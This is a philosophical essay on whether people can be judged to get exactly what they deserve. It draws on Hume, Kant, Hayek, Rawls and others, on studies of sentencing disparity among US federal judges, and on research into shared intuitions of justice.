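If believing in a just world makes people happier, that is a reason to be glad they believe it, but it doesn't show that such a world would be good. People can get all the comfort of the belief in a very unjust world, just as a patient may sleep better because she thinks her surgeon has never made a mistake, even if he has made several.

The harm the belief does is no argument against a perfectly just world either. People who blame an innocent victim are wrong because she is innocent. In a world where everyone got what they deserved, people who thought a sufferer deserved her pain would be right. There might still be other reasons to dislike that world, such as the difficulties it creates for compassion.

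A sceptic might also use Lerner's theory to argue that we prefer Ross's matched world only because we need to feel safe. This could explain why people want their own efforts to pay off. It is less convincing when Ann and Victor live on separate islands and nobody else will ever learn what happens to them, because our safety does not depend on which of them falls ill.

Wishing for a just world can even conflict with believing in one, because someone who is convinced that everyone already gets what they deserve sees no injustice to correct. In the 1966 experiment, the students who condemned what they saw rated the victim almost exactly the same on average as the students who had secured her a reward. Those who condemned it seem to have been able to think well of her because they accepted that she was suffering unjustly.

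## Hume's rule of giving most to the most virtuous: can anyone judge desert?

Lerner's observers judged a stranger's character after watching her for ten minutes. Careful judges with more time would surely do better. But in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume thought a society would fall apart if it tried to share out its wealth by judging people's virtue.

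Hume imagined a creature that can reason but knows nothing about human nature, and asked which rules of property it would choose for the public good. Its most obvious idea would be to give the largest possessions to the most virtuous people, so that everyone's power to do good matched their wish to do it. Hume thought this rule would suit a "perfect theocracy", in which an infinitely intelligent being decided every case. But he thought human beings could not follow it, because merit is naturally hard to discern and people think too highly of their own. The rule would give no definite guidance, and society would dissolve. He recalled the religious fanatics of the English civil wars, who held that only saints should inherit the earth, and thought magistrates were right to treat such people like common robbers.

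Hume presents the rule as attractive because virtuous people would do more good with their wealth, not because they deserve it. The rule also distributes wealth rather than happiness. But anyone who wants to give people the happiness they deserve must also find out how virtuous they are, and so faces the same two obstacles.

Self-conceit does the most damage where merit is hard to judge. Suppose five members of the furniture workshop have $4,000 to divide according to virtue, and each sincerely believes that he or she deserves $1,000. Their claims add up to $5,000, and they have no way to find out who is mistaken. If they divided the money according to output, they might overrate themselves just as much, but they could check their claims by counting the chairs each person made.

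Hume preferred rules that depend on facts people can check. He thought people should keep what they produce, leave it to their children, trade by consent and keep their promises, because these rules encourage work, commerce and trust. Under them, the vicious grandson in Feldman and Skow's example keeps the whole fortune. Hume would presumably accept this result for the sake of having rules that work.

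Hume was more sympathetic to dividing wealth equally than to dividing it by virtue, and admitted that inequality takes more satisfaction from the poor than it gives to the rich. But he thought that only a "most rigorous inquisition" could keep everyone equal, and that officials with so much power would become tyrants. Rewarding virtue would require even closer inspection, because officials would have to examine people's characters as well as their property.

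This argument is only against a law, and it still allows us to judge people. At the start of the *Enquiry*, Hume says that nobody can seriously believe that all characters equally deserve our regard. He also thinks a philosopher can list the qualities that make up personal merit with little risk of error, by asking himself which ones he would like others to see in him. So by Hume's account we know what the virtues are. It is much harder to tell how much virtue a particular person has.

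### Hidden motives

Suppose a town adopts Hume's rule and has one farm to give away. Ruth gives 10 percent of her income to the poor. Simon gives 4 percent, but he once jumped into a flooded river to save a stranger. To decide which of them deserves the farm, a judge would need to know their motives, their circumstances and how much of their goodness is due to luck. She would also need a scale for comparing generosity with courage, and she would have to be unbiased.

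Ruth may give because the poor need the money, or because she likes being thanked. Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), held that we can never be completely certain from experience whether anyone has acted purely from duty. Ruth can't be certain by examining herself either, because a hidden impulse of self-love may have moved her even if duty seems to be the only motive strong enough to explain her gifts. Kant thought we like to flatter ourselves that our motives are noble, and that we keep running into "the dear self" when we look closely at what people do.

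Kant held that we can never be sure of our own motives. *The Shadow of Virtue*, an article in the Kantian Journal under the German title *Der Schatten der Tugend*, calls this one of the most peculiar features of his philosophy, because he also thought we have a firm sense of our duties. Ware calls it Kant's "Opacity Thesis" and notes that in lectures from the mid-1780s, Kant called self-examination the primary duty to oneself. So Kant expected people to keep testing their motives despite this uncertainty.

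Complete certainty is a very high standard, and juries reach reasonable conclusions about motives without it. If Ruth gives in secret and keeps giving when she is short of money, the judge has similar evidence, and it is good evidence that she isn't doing it for thanks. But the judge would still be making a good guess, and a perfectly just world requires that what people get exactly match what they deserve.

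Hume's rule would also weaken the judge's evidence. She couldn't tell whether Ruth gave for the reward, just as Ann's neighbors couldn't tell whether Ann returned the wallet for one.

### Hayek on effort and circumstances

The judge must also know how hard these acts were for Ruth and Simon. Ruth may give up a holiday for her 10 percent, while Simon may go without meals for his 4 percent. He may also be such a strong swimmer that the river was hardly dangerous for him.

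The economist Friedrich Hayek used this difficulty to argue against rewarding merit in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). By merit he meant what makes a person's conduct praiseworthy, not how much its results benefit others. To judge someone's merit, we would have to know what they knew at the time, how much effort and self-denial their action took, and whether they used their opportunities as they should have. We rarely know all this, but we can usually tell whether a service is worth paying for.

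Hayek thought that rewarding merit would also make people less free. Someone would have to decide what each person ought to have done, and people would earn their living by satisfying that authority instead of acting on their own knowledge and taking their own risks. A carpenter who wanted to try a new kind of chair would have to convince the judges that the attempt was praiseworthy. Hayek also thought we want people to be useful with as little pain and sacrifice as possible, rather than to have as much merit as possible. If Nadia's quick hands make her work easy, her chairs are just as useful to her customers.

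Hayek was also concerned about people who do badly. If everyone believed that incomes matched merit, a poor man would have to accept his poverty as a judgment on his character. Hayek thought such a man would find life more bearable in a society where people openly admitted that success often doesn't match merit. If Lerner is right that people need to believe in a just world, they may find that hard to admit.

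These are strong reasons not to let officials set everyone's income according to merit. They don't show that merit is unreal, and Hayek assumes, when he contrasts merit with value, that people can have merit that nobody pays for. They also don't apply to a God who matches happiness to virtue, since God would know the obstacles each person faced and could leave people free to act on their own judgment.

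Desert might also guide a society without anyone having to judge individuals. David Miller, in *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert*, suggests using it to choose institutions. A government could try to remove whatever predictably gives people more or less than they deserve, such as monopolies or discrimination in hiring. This avoids many of Hayek's difficulties, but it works because Miller is concerned with the income people deserve for their contributions, and a law against monopolies would do little to make generous people happier than miserly ones.

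### Luck in talent and character

Ruth grew up in a generous family, while Simon's parents taught him to trust nobody. If the judge should allow for this, how would she do it?

Kant thought nobody could judge desert exactly. In a note in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he wrote that the real merit or guilt of actions, even our own, remains entirely hidden from us. We can never determine how much of a person's character comes from freedom and how much from a good or bad temperament for which nobody is responsible, so we can pass "no perfectly just judgments."

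But Kant did not think we should stop blaming people. In the same part of the book, he describes a man who causes trouble by telling a malicious lie. We can explain the lie by his poor education, bad company, thoughtlessness and natural lack of shame. Kant says we still blame him, because reason could have made him tell the truth whatever his past had been, and at the moment he lies, the guilt is entirely his. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that real guilt is hidden. Perhaps we can know that the liar is to blame without knowing exactly how much blame he deserves. We could then reproach him, but we still couldn't give him precisely the happiness he deserves.

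Some invented numbers show why the exact amount is difficult to find. Suppose people with an upbringing like Ruth's give 9 percent of their income on average, and people with an upbringing like Simon's give 1 percent. Ruth then gives 1 point more than expected and Simon gives 3 points more, so Simon seems to deserve more credit. But he has had an unusually warm temperament since birth. If people with both his upbringing and his temperament give 5 percent on average, he gives 1 point less than expected.

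The judge could go on allowing for other causes, such as Simon's health and his friends, until she was comparing him only with people exactly like him. If determinism is true, all of them give 4 percent, and no difference is left for him to deserve credit for. If determinism is false, some difference might remain, perhaps because of his free choice. But the judge could never rule out chance or a cause she had overlooked.

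According to Miller, the nineteenth-century English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it impossible in practice to separate the part of someone's achievement that is due to free choice from the part due to natural gifts and favorable circumstances. Rawls thought that even the willingness to make an effort depends on people's circumstances. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he called the idea of rewarding desert "impracticable" because we have no way to discount the greater good fortune of some people.

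That is an objection to the judge's methods, and it leaves open whether people deserve anything. Many readers have found a deeper objection in Rawls, that people can't deserve rewards for their talents or efforts because they don't deserve their talents or the character behind their efforts. *Rawls against desert*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, defends a narrower reading of the passage they usually cite. On that reading, Rawls was denying that talented people should have more say in which scheme of cooperation a society adopts, and wasn't asking whether they should get more within it.

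The deeper objection, which Rawls may or may not have held, assumes that if a person deserves something because of a certain feature, she must also deserve to have that feature. She would then have to deserve that feature because of a further one, which she would also have to deserve, and so on without end, so nobody could deserve anything, however free or admirable they were.

Miller rejects the assumption that a person can deserve a reward only if he also deserves everything that helped him earn it. He imagines a talented person who admits he did nothing to deserve his natural abilities, but says he chose to develop them and used them to benefit others. Miller thinks this person can reasonably expect a reward in proportion to his contribution. As with Usain Bolt's medal, we need not ask how much he owes to his genes. On this view, a judge can ignore much of what Kant said she could never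 know.

Miller does not extend this reply to moral desert. He accepts that if rewards were for moral desert, we would have reason to discount natural talent completely, because only virtuous character would count. So the judge should give Ruth no extra credit for the larger sums her talent for business lets her give. It is still unclear whether the judge should also discount the generous character that Ruth owes to her parents. Doing so would require the same endless adjustments as Simon's case. The judge's task is easier without that discount, but Simon may then lose the farm because of how his parents raised him.

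### Comparing unlike virtues

Even if the judge knew everything about Ruth and Simon, she would still have to compare generosity with courage. Suppose she gives Ruth 9 points for generosity and 4 for courage, and Simon 4 and 8. If both virtues count equally, Ruth wins by 13 to 12. If courage counts one and a half times as much as generosity, Simon wins by 16 to 15. The judge could not work out which weights to use by learning more about either of them.

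Rawls thought a free society would never agree on the weights. According to *Rawls against desert*, one of his basic objections was that reasonable people disagree about what is valuable, which seems to rule out a workable public standard of desert. Miller is more hopeful about weighing effort against contribution. He suggests that a school could give one prize to the best student and another to the one who tried hardest, or combine the two into a single judgment, and he sees no reason why people couldn't agree on how much each should count. Separate prizes are a sensible solution where there are several things to give, but the town has only one farm, and a person has only one level of happiness at a time.

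Williams doubts that we can rank everyone on a single moral scale. He explains that Kant could do so because Kant thought everyone has the same capacity to obey the moral law and differs only in how willing they are to use it. The judge would then be able to compare Ruth with Simon by the goodness of their wills, but Kant said nobody can observe how good a person's will is.

A criminal court has an easier job in this respect, because it can find a man guilty of theft without deciding whether he is a better person than his neighbor. Samuel Kahn, in *Kant's Theory of Conscience*, notes that Kant distinguished judging people's merit from judging their guilt or innocence. Judging merit involves comparing people with one another, and Kant left that to God.

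Rawls also argued that a judge can't begin with people's moral worth. M. W. Jackson's *Desert after Rawls* quotes Rawls's remark that a society organized mainly to reward moral desert would be like one "having the institution of property in order to punish thieves". Nobody can be a thief until there are rules about property, and similarly we can't say who is a just person until we know what justice requires. This seems right about honesty in business, but less so about Simon's courage, since we can admire him for saving a drowning stranger without first settling how society should distribute its wealth.

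### Is impartiality enough?

Neither Ruth nor her cousin should judge her claim to the farm. Many philosophers have therefore asked what an *impartial spectator* would think, meaning an imagined observer who knows the facts and has no personal stake.

The most famous version is in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) by Hume's friend Adam Smith. Smith held that a person deserves reward if an impartial spectator would share the gratitude others feel toward him, and punishment if the spectator would share their resentment. If the rescued stranger is grateful to Simon, the spectator can imagine being in the stranger's place and feel grateful too, but if the stranger resents Simon for tearing his coat, the spectator won't share that resentment.

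Smith noticed that even impartial people let luck affect their judgments. He thought it obvious in the abstract that merit depends on what people intend. But we feel less grateful to a man who tries to save someone and fails than to one who succeeds. Smith called this an irregularity in our feelings but thought it useful, because if we resented bad intentions as much as bad actions, courts would become inquisitions into everyone's private thoughts. So he agreed with Hume that it would be dangerous for human officials to try to track merit precisely.

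Kant uses a spectator for a simpler purpose. He says that a rational and impartial spectator could never be pleased to see someone with no trace of a good will prosper without interruption, and he concludes that a good will seems to be necessary even for being worthy of happiness. The spectator never has to find out what anyone's will is like, because Kant tells us, just as Ross tells us who is virtuous in his two worlds. Such a spectator can help us decide whether virtue should bring happiness, but not whether Ruth is virtuous.

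Impartiality alone isn't enough, since someone who decided between Ruth and Simon by flipping a coin would be impartial. In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth listed what else a judge would need. His *ideal observer* knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine what any situation is like for everyone involved. The observer also has no personal interests or attachments, judges consistently and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any such observer would approve of it. We can extend the idea to desert by saying that Ruth deserves more than Simon if any ideal observer would think it fitting for her to have more.

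Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, objected in 1955 that two ideal observers could disagree. Suppose both know everything about Ruth and Simon and have nothing to gain, but one observer is moved more by generosity and the other by courage. They might also disagree about luck. Williams observes that many people today think that if we knew everything about a person, we would see her as a complicated set of causes and effects, and no longer as the source of her actions. An observer who reacted this way might think that nobody deserves anything, while another might go on admiring Ruth.

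We could rule out such disagreements by adding that an ideal observer gives each virtue its proper weight. But then we would need to know those weights already, so the observer couldn't help us find them. If we allow the disagreements, Firth's approach implies that neither Ruth nor Simon is more deserving, since not every ideal observer would favor the same person. There might then be no single perfectly just distribution of happiness.

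### Do ideal judges discover desert or define it?

If ideal judges discover what people deserve, their approval is evidence of it, much as a good thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature. When two of them disagree, at least one is wrong. If their approval *makes* people deserving, they can't all be wrong, but it is hard to see what reason they could have to approve of one person over another.

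Feldman and Skow describe a terrorist leader who admires a follower for bombing a school. Suppose every ideal observer admired the bomber too. Anyone who would still deny that he deserves admiration must think that the observers only discover desert. Those who think the observers define desert can reply that nobody who fully imagined the children's terror would admire him. This is probably true, but it suggests that he deserves condemnation because of what he did to the children, and that the observers condemn him because they understand what he did.

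So it seems better to treat the ideal observer as a test than as a definition. People who fall short of its standards can still use it by hearing both sides, imagining the victim's position and excluding the judge's relatives. These steps remove some errors, but they won't settle how much weight the town should give to generosity and courage.

### Kleingeld's problem

Kant's doubts about judging people create a difficulty for his own ethics, because he thought we have a duty to promote the highest good, which joins complete virtue with the happiness it deserves. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Kant on ‘Good’, the Good, and the Duty to Promote the Highest Good* (2016), points out that such a duty would seem to require us to act as moral judges, which Kant firmly rules out as impossible. We can spell out the problem as five claims that cannot all be true:

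1. We have a duty to promote the highest good.
2. Promoting the highest good means trying to make each person's happiness proportional to his or her virtue.
3. To do that, we would have to know how virtuous each person is.
4. We can't know how virtuous anyone is.
5. Nobody has a duty to do what is impossible.

Kleingeld's solution is to change the second claim. She distinguishes two ideas of the highest good in Kant's writings. One is happiness in proportion to virtue in an individual. The other is a "moral world", in which everyone is completely virtuous and their virtuous actions make people happy. She sets aside the proportional idea, which she thinks needs separate treatment, and defends a duty to promote a moral world.

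People can promote such a world without measuring anyone's virtue. Kant held that each of us has a duty to improve our own character and to promote other people's happiness by helping them achieve their permissible aims. If everyone did this and succeeded, everyone would be virtuous and happy. The duty to promote the highest good therefore requires nothing more of us.

Kleingeld compares it to working for a boss who tells you to make a wheel, then to make another, then to weld some tubes together. When you see the whole list, you realize you are building a bicycle. You have no extra task, but you now understand what the tasks are for. In the same way, someone who visits a sick neighbor can see herself as helping to build a moral world, and she needn't ask whether he deserves the visit.

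This is an attractive way to understand Kant's duty, but it doesn't settle exactly what each person deserves. When everyone is completely virtuous, nobody has to decide how much less happiness a bad person should get. But our world contains people like Victor, and if we all tried to make him happy, he might end up with more than he deserves. Kant's example of executing the last murderer also requires human judges to find him guilty, even if they don't have to rank him against anyone else.

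### A duty to judge together

Williams argues that we have a duty to judge one another because we are fallible and because we influence one another's characters. Some people draw the opposite conclusion from these difficulties, that we should not judge one another at all.

His argument begins with the fact that actions set examples. Suppose a man in an office regularly takes credit for other people's work and his colleagues say nothing. They are in effect giving him permission, even if they think they are avoiding judgment. Others become more likely to do the same, and newcomers learn that this is how people behave there. So if he is acting wrongly, his colleagues have erred too, by helping to make a bad rule for everyone.

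Williams adds that many wrongdoers don't know they are doing wrong. Vices also distort people's sense of what is right. A bully may think that others owe him obedience, and a timid follower may mistake the bully's cruelty for strength. This undermines Kant's hope that people would at least recognize the duties they were breaking, so that everyone else could keep each person's selfishness in check. In general, the more people need correction, the less likely they are to listen to it and the less fit to correct others. Unlike an infallible and all-powerful God, we need other people to correct our judgments, since anyone may have such a blind spot, and to help us act on them, since one person's disapproval rarely stops a bully.

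This also changes what bad people deserve. Williams imagines the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet dozing contentedly in a retirement home under a morphine drip. He finds this unappealing but bearable. He would find it worse if influential people still visited to pay their respects, and intolerable if Pinochet still ruled over others. Williams cares most that wicked people don't succeed in their characteristic projects or win admiration for them. They should suffer in the limited sense that others refuse to accept how they treat people. Good people deserve cooperation, gratitude and recognition.

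Williams uses this to answer the worry about luck. He agrees that it is unfair that some people have had a worse moral education than others. But he argues that people deserve to decide the terms on which the rest of us must live with them only to the extent that their conduct merits approval. The office colleagues can therefore refuse to let the man take credit for their work, even if his parents taught him to do it.

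This is a good reply to people who think uncertainty is always a reason to stay silent. It also suits the judgments we most often have to make, since the colleagues only need to recognize that the man shouldn't take credit for what others did. They don't have to compare his dishonesty with his courage or know exactly why he behaves as he does.

But judging together is not always an improvement. Suppose three people each judge correctly 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority will be right about 78 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right only about 35 percent of the time. And people who learn their morals from one another tend to make the same mistakes. Hume's fanatics presumably agreed among themselves about who the saints were. Williams is aware that bad company corrupts people's judgment, and he says no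 one can be certain in advance of being a competent judge. His argument shows that we need to listen to others, but not which ones to trust.

Williams also gives up exact desert. He rejects the idea of adding up all of a person's virtues, subtracting the vices and matching the total with happiness. He says that there is no "last judgment" for human beings, because we judge people partway through their lives and usually to decide how to go on dealing with them. This makes sense for the office, but it is less helpful with Kant's murderer if the islanders leave him behind forever. He can no longer set an example or impose his terms on anyone, so Williams's reasons for resisting him would no longer apply, but a retributivist would say that he deserves to suffer just as much as before.

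Williams also does not try to say which particular punishments wrongdoers should receive. Colleagues can reject a man's behavior without quantifying what he deserves, but a judge who sends him to prison has to decide for how long.

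## The same offender before many judges: sentencing experiments

When two judges give two thieves different sentences, the difference might come from the judges or from the thieves. Researchers can test this by asking many judges to sentence the same thief. Partridge and Eldridge (1974) did this in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* with fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The judges had started the project themselves because they were concerned that a defendant's sentence depended on which of them he got.

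Over six weeks, each judge received up to thirty presentence reports, which probation officers write about an offender's crime, record and circumstances. Twenty came from real cases typical of the courts' work, with names and places changed.

One of the twenty offenders was a union official over forty. A court had convicted him on nine counts of loan-sharking and related tax crimes. He had three earlier convictions for other kinds of offense and had been behind bars twice. Partridge and Eldridge ranked 45 sentences for him from most to least severe:

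| Position in the ranking | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 20 years | $65,000 |
| Twelfth most severe | 15 years | None |
| Middle | 10 years | $50,000 |
| Twelfth least severe | 8 years | $20,000 |
| Least severe | 3 years | None |

The harshest judge gave the offender a sentence almost seven times as long as the mildest judge did. Parole would have narrowed the gap in years but not the ratio. He could have applied for release after one year under the mildest sentence and after six years and eight months under the harshest.

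In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the offender should go to prison. For a securities fraud, the most severe sentence was two years in prison and a $2,500 fine, and the least severe was the fine alone.

Nobody was going to serve these sentences, so the judges may have thought less carefully than usual. Partridge and Eldridge checked this by looking at judges with more than five years on the bench and at eight kinds of crime they knew well. The sentences varied about as much, which suggests that carelessness was not the main cause.

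Partridge and Eldridge compared the judges' positions in thirteen of the cases and found only three who were consistently at the harsh or lenient end, so the differences were not due to a few unusual judges either. One judge whose average position was near the middle gave the mildest sentence in one case and the second harshest in another. Each judge might have sentenced rationally and consistently, but if so, they did it in many different ways.

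These judges had the same facts and no personal stake, two things philosophers usually ask of an ideal judge, yet their sentences differed by many years.

### Disagreeing about desert or about something else?

A judge may give a long sentence because she thinks the offender deserves it, or because she wants to frighten others or keep him away from the public. We can learn about desert only from sentences given for the first reason.

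Suppose, with invented numbers, that one judge thinks the union official deserves 5 years and adds 5 more to deter other loan sharks. A second judge thinks he deserves 10 and adds nothing. Both sentence him to 10 years, although the second thinks he deserves twice as much punishment as the first does. A third judge agrees with the first about what he deserves but doesn't believe in deterrence, so she gives him 5 years, half the first judge's sentence.

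Partridge and Eldridge collected sentences but not the judges' reasons for them, so their results can't separate these possibilities. In a more specific question, they asked the judges how they would have sentenced a doctor convicted of fraud or of moving stolen securities if he had pleaded guilty instead of going to trial. Of 47 judges, 24 would have changed nothing and 19 would have reduced the sentence. Those 19 may have thought that a man who admits his crime deserves less, or they may have wanted to reward defendants for saving the court a trial.

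Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, did ask judges about the aims of sentencing. In 1979, interviewers showed 264 federal trial judges from across the country sixteen invented cases of bank robbery or fraud. Each case consisted of seven facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. The main analyses cover 208 of the judges.

The facts of the cases accounted for 45 percent of the variation in prison terms. They would have accounted for all of it if the judges had agreed in every case. Another 21 percent came from some judges being harsher overall than others, and about 23 percent came from judges reacting differently to the same facts, above all to whether the crime was robbery or fraud. Who the judge was therefore mattered about as much as what the offender had done. The cases were deliberately extreme, with offenders who had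 either no arrests or twelve, which probably made the facts look more important than they are in ordinary cases.

The judges also named the main aim of their sentences in four of the cases. In one, a man between 18 and 24 with no criminal record had pleaded guilty to helping in a bank robbery. The robbers took less than $1,000 and seriously injured someone with a weapon. Of the 101 judges who gave an aim for this case, 39 percent wanted to deter other people, 25 percent to rehabilitate the man, 18 percent to deter him, and 8 percent to keep him off the streets. Only 10 percent named retribution, which the questionnaire defined as giving him what he deserved.

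Retribution was just as rare overall, at 11 percent of the answers. Where the aim affected the prison term, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets usually gave the longest terms, and those who wanted to rehabilitate him gave the shortest. This might suggest that the judges disagreed mostly about how to prevent crime, and might have agreed much better if asked only what each offender deserved.

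The evidence for this is weak, though. As Clancy and colleagues point out, the judges named their aims after choosing their sentences, so a judge who had just given a long sentence might have looked for an aim to justify it. Some of the links between aims and sentences would also turn up by chance as often as one time in five. And most judges thought at least one other aim applied to some extent, so a judge who mainly wanted to deter robbers could still have refused to give this robber more than he deserved.

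A more direct test would compare only judges who named retribution in the same case. If their sentences still differed widely, they would probably be disagreeing about desert. But only about ten judges named retribution for the young robber, and Clancy and colleagues report no such comparison. Their study shows that judges pursue different aims, which Partridge and Eldridge's study could not show, but it doesn't show how much judges would still disagree if desert were their only aim.

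### How bad is a year in prison?

Judges who agree about the aim of sentencing and about the offender could still choose different sentences, because they disagree about how severe a given sentence is. If two judges both think a robber deserves a moderately severe punishment, one may consider that to be two years in prison and the other six.

Clancy and colleagues asked judges to rate the severity of various combinations of prison, supervision and fines, then used each judge's ratings to score the sentences that judge had given. Differences in the judges' perceptions of severity accounted for 39 percent of the variation in these scores, while the facts of the cases accounted for 14 percent. Part of the 39 percent comes from the method, since a judge who rates every sentence as harsh will get high scores whatever sentences he gives. But the difficulty of judging severity is real, and it matters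 a great deal for exact desert, because someone who knew precisely how much suffering an offender deserved would still have to know how much a year in prison would cause him.

### Agreement on the order of crimes

Ordinary people seem to agree much more when they only have to rank crimes. Robinson and Kurzban argue in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007) that people's intuitions about physical aggression, theft and deception in transactions are specific and widely shared. In their main study, people read 24 short descriptions of crimes and ranked them by how much punishment each offender deserved.

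Jones, Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice*, report the result as a *coefficient of concordance*, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if there is no agreement at all. It was 0.95. They compare this with other studies in which people ranked things:

| What people ranked | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Crimes, by deserved punishment | 0.95 |
| Groups of spots, by brightness | 0.95 |
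| Eight travel destinations, by attractiveness | 0.52 |
| Twenty economics journals, by quality (ranked by economists) | 0.095 |

This result is remarkable because many legal scholars had thought the question hopelessly subjective. But a coefficient this high doesn't require people to agree about fine distinctions. If a large number of people all sorted the 24 crimes into the same four classes of six, from least to most serious, and then each ordered the crimes within each class at random, the coefficient would still be about 0.94.

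Agreement also depends on which crimes are chosen. Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010), in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*, explain that the 24 descriptions relied only on principles that nearly everyone already accepted, such as that injuring a person is worse than damaging property, and that causing harm on purpose is worse than causing it carelessly. In one description, the offender steals a clock radio from a car. Robinson and his coauthors would expect less agreement if he had stolen the ashes of the owner's father, because people disagree about how much those are worth. Robinson and Kurzban's second study included crimes such as drunk driving, drug offenses, date rape and prostitution, and people disagreed much more there.

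Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) object that people with different cultural outlooks also disagree about the crimes they supposedly agree on, because they disagree about which acts count as those crimes. Nearly everyone thinks rape and theft are wrong, but people argue about whether a male student who continues having sex with a woman who repeatedly objects has raped her, and about whether sharing a copy of a song with friends is anything like stealing.

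Robinson and colleagues reply that they never claimed people agree about every case of theft or violence. They define the "core" of wrongdoing as whatever people agree about to a high degree, and leave its extent to further research. This answers the charge that they were wrong about the disputed cases, but it also makes their claim more modest, because their discovery is then that a core exists. A case like the student's falls outside the core once enough people disagree about it, but a judge of everyone's deserts would still have to decide it.

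### Why an order does not give an amount

The judges in the 1974 study also agreed on which offender to punish more, at least when one crime was much more serious than the other. Every judge who sentenced the union official gave him at least three years in prison, though their sentences differed by as much as 17 years. No judge gave a perjurer in another case more than one year and a $1,000 fine.

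Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that people agree about relative blame but not about the absolute amount of punishment. Jones and colleagues think the amounts follow once a society has chosen its most severe punishment, whether that is death, life imprisonment or fifteen years. Each lesser offender then gets the sentence that puts him in his proper place below the worst offender.

But fixing the top of the scale doesn't settle how far apart the lower sentences should be. If murderers get 15 years, thieves could get 1 year and robbers 3, or thieves could get 5 and robbers 10, and the crimes would be ranked in the same order. Robinson answers in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal* that there are many distinguishable cases and only a limited number of meaningfully different punishments, so each case must get a specific sentence.

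This works only if we spread the cases evenly along the scale, and then the sentence for one crime depends on how finely we divide the others. Suppose there are 15 kinds of crime, the worst gets 15 years, and robbery is the tenth from the bottom. With even steps of one year, a robber gets 10 years. Now suppose lawmakers merge five minor kinds of theft into one. Robbery is then sixth of 11, and spreading the 15 years evenly over 11 steps gives a robber about 8 years, even though robbery is as bad as it was before.

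This may not matter much for a legal system. Robinson and his colleagues want the law to match the community's sense of justice so that people will respect and obey it, and a scale that ranks crimes correctly may be enough for that.

A world where everyone gets exactly what they deserve requires more than agreement on how to rank people, because it has to give each person a particular level of welfare. People can agree on the ranking and still disagree about whether anyone deserves to suffer. A retributivist may put the welfare a murderer deserves at −10, while someone who thinks nobody deserves to suffer puts it at 0. Both can rank him below everyone else, but he suffers only in the world the retributivist considers perfectly just.

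### Making judges agree

In the 1980s, the US Congress created a commission to write sentencing guidelines that would reduce the differences between judges' sentences. The guidelines took effect on November 1, 1987. They gave judges a narrow range for each case and limited how far they could depart from it. The range comes from a table that combines the seriousness of the offense, on a scale of 43 levels, with the offender's record. For example, the range for a first offender at level 20 is 33 to 41 months in prison.

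The guidelines brought judges somewhat closer together. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith estimated in 1999 that the average sentences of two typical judges with comparable cases differed by about 17 percent just before the guidelines and about 11 percent in the first years after them. These figures are much smaller than the gaps in the 1974 experiment because they compare judges' averages over many cases, and a judge who is harsh in one case and lenient in another can have an ordinary average.

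In 2005, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the guidelines were only advisory. Judges must still calculate the range, but they may give a sentence outside it. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2019 that in most of the 30 cities it studied, a defendant's sentence had come to depend more on which judge in the courthouse he got.

Even if guidelines removed every difference between judges, their agreement would not be evidence that the sentences were deserved, because judges who follow the same table will agree whether or not it is right. The commission based the first guidelines partly on the average sentences judges had given. If those judges were like the ones Clancy and colleagues interviewed, the averages mixed beliefs about desert with hopes of deterring some offenders and rehabilitating others.

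Clancy and colleagues had foreseen part of this in 1981. They thought judges already followed their own guidelines, and that official ones would replace each judge's system with one created by a commission. The change can still make sentences fairer relative to one another. If two equally guilty robbers both get 37 months, neither can complain that the other got a lighter sentence, though both may have deserved 20 months, or 60.

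## A skating medal and a slave's labour: do human institutions decide what is deserved?

The US Sentencing Commission chose the ranges in its sentencing table, and other commissioners might have chosen other numbers. In eighteenth-century England, a court could hang a man for stealing goods worth forty shillings from a house. Today he would probably get a short sentence or none.

Someone might conclude that what people deserve always depends on rules that people make. Those rules vary by time and place, and on this view no further standard could make one set more accurate than another. "Exactly what they deserve" would then have no fixed meaning, and a perfectly just world would only be one where people applied their own rules without mistakes.

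Everyone agrees that people make rules and that the rules vary. The objection depends on the claim that there is no standard beyond these rules. Several famous thinkers have described justice as a human product, but their arguments support that claim less than one might expect.

### Thrasymachus, Callicles, Hobbes and Hume

In Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Thrasymachus claims that justice is the advantage of the stronger. He argues that rulers everywhere make laws that benefit themselves and then tell their subjects that it is just to obey. Socrates answers that rulers sometimes mistakenly pass laws that harm themselves, so obeying them does not always serve their advantage. Thrasymachus may still be right about why people call certain things just. But if he thinks the subjects are being cheated, he must have some idea of what they should have had instead.

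In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles says that the weak majority invents laws, and praises and blames people, to frighten the strong out of taking more than an equal share. But he also thinks nature shows that better and stronger men ought to have more. So he attacks conventional justice because he believes in a kind of desert that doesn't depend on convention.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes comes closer to the objection. He argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that justice consists in keeping agreements, and that nobody can rely on agreements until a government enforces them. Without a common power there is no law, and so no injustice. Someone who has done his part under a contract merits what the other side promised. Any other merit, Hobbes wrote, is not due by justice and "is rewarded of grace only." So if Simon saves a stranger from a flooded river, justice gives him no claim to a reward unless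 someone promised him one. But Hobbes also listed gratitude among the laws of nature, which bind people's consciences even before there is a government. If Feinberg is right that people deserve gratitude first and rewards second, Hobbes's account still allows for the more basic kind of desert.

Hume thought that people invented justice because they are only somewhat generous and goods are scarce. They do better if they leave each other's possessions alone, and they can settle into doing so without promising anything, as two men in a boat fall into rowing together. By justice he mainly meant respect for property and promises. He called its rules artificial but "not arbitrary", because any society would need rules of roughly this kind. He also thought that we approve of kindness without needing any convention. So he could say that a kind person merited approval even before there were rules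 of property, when nobody owned a farm.
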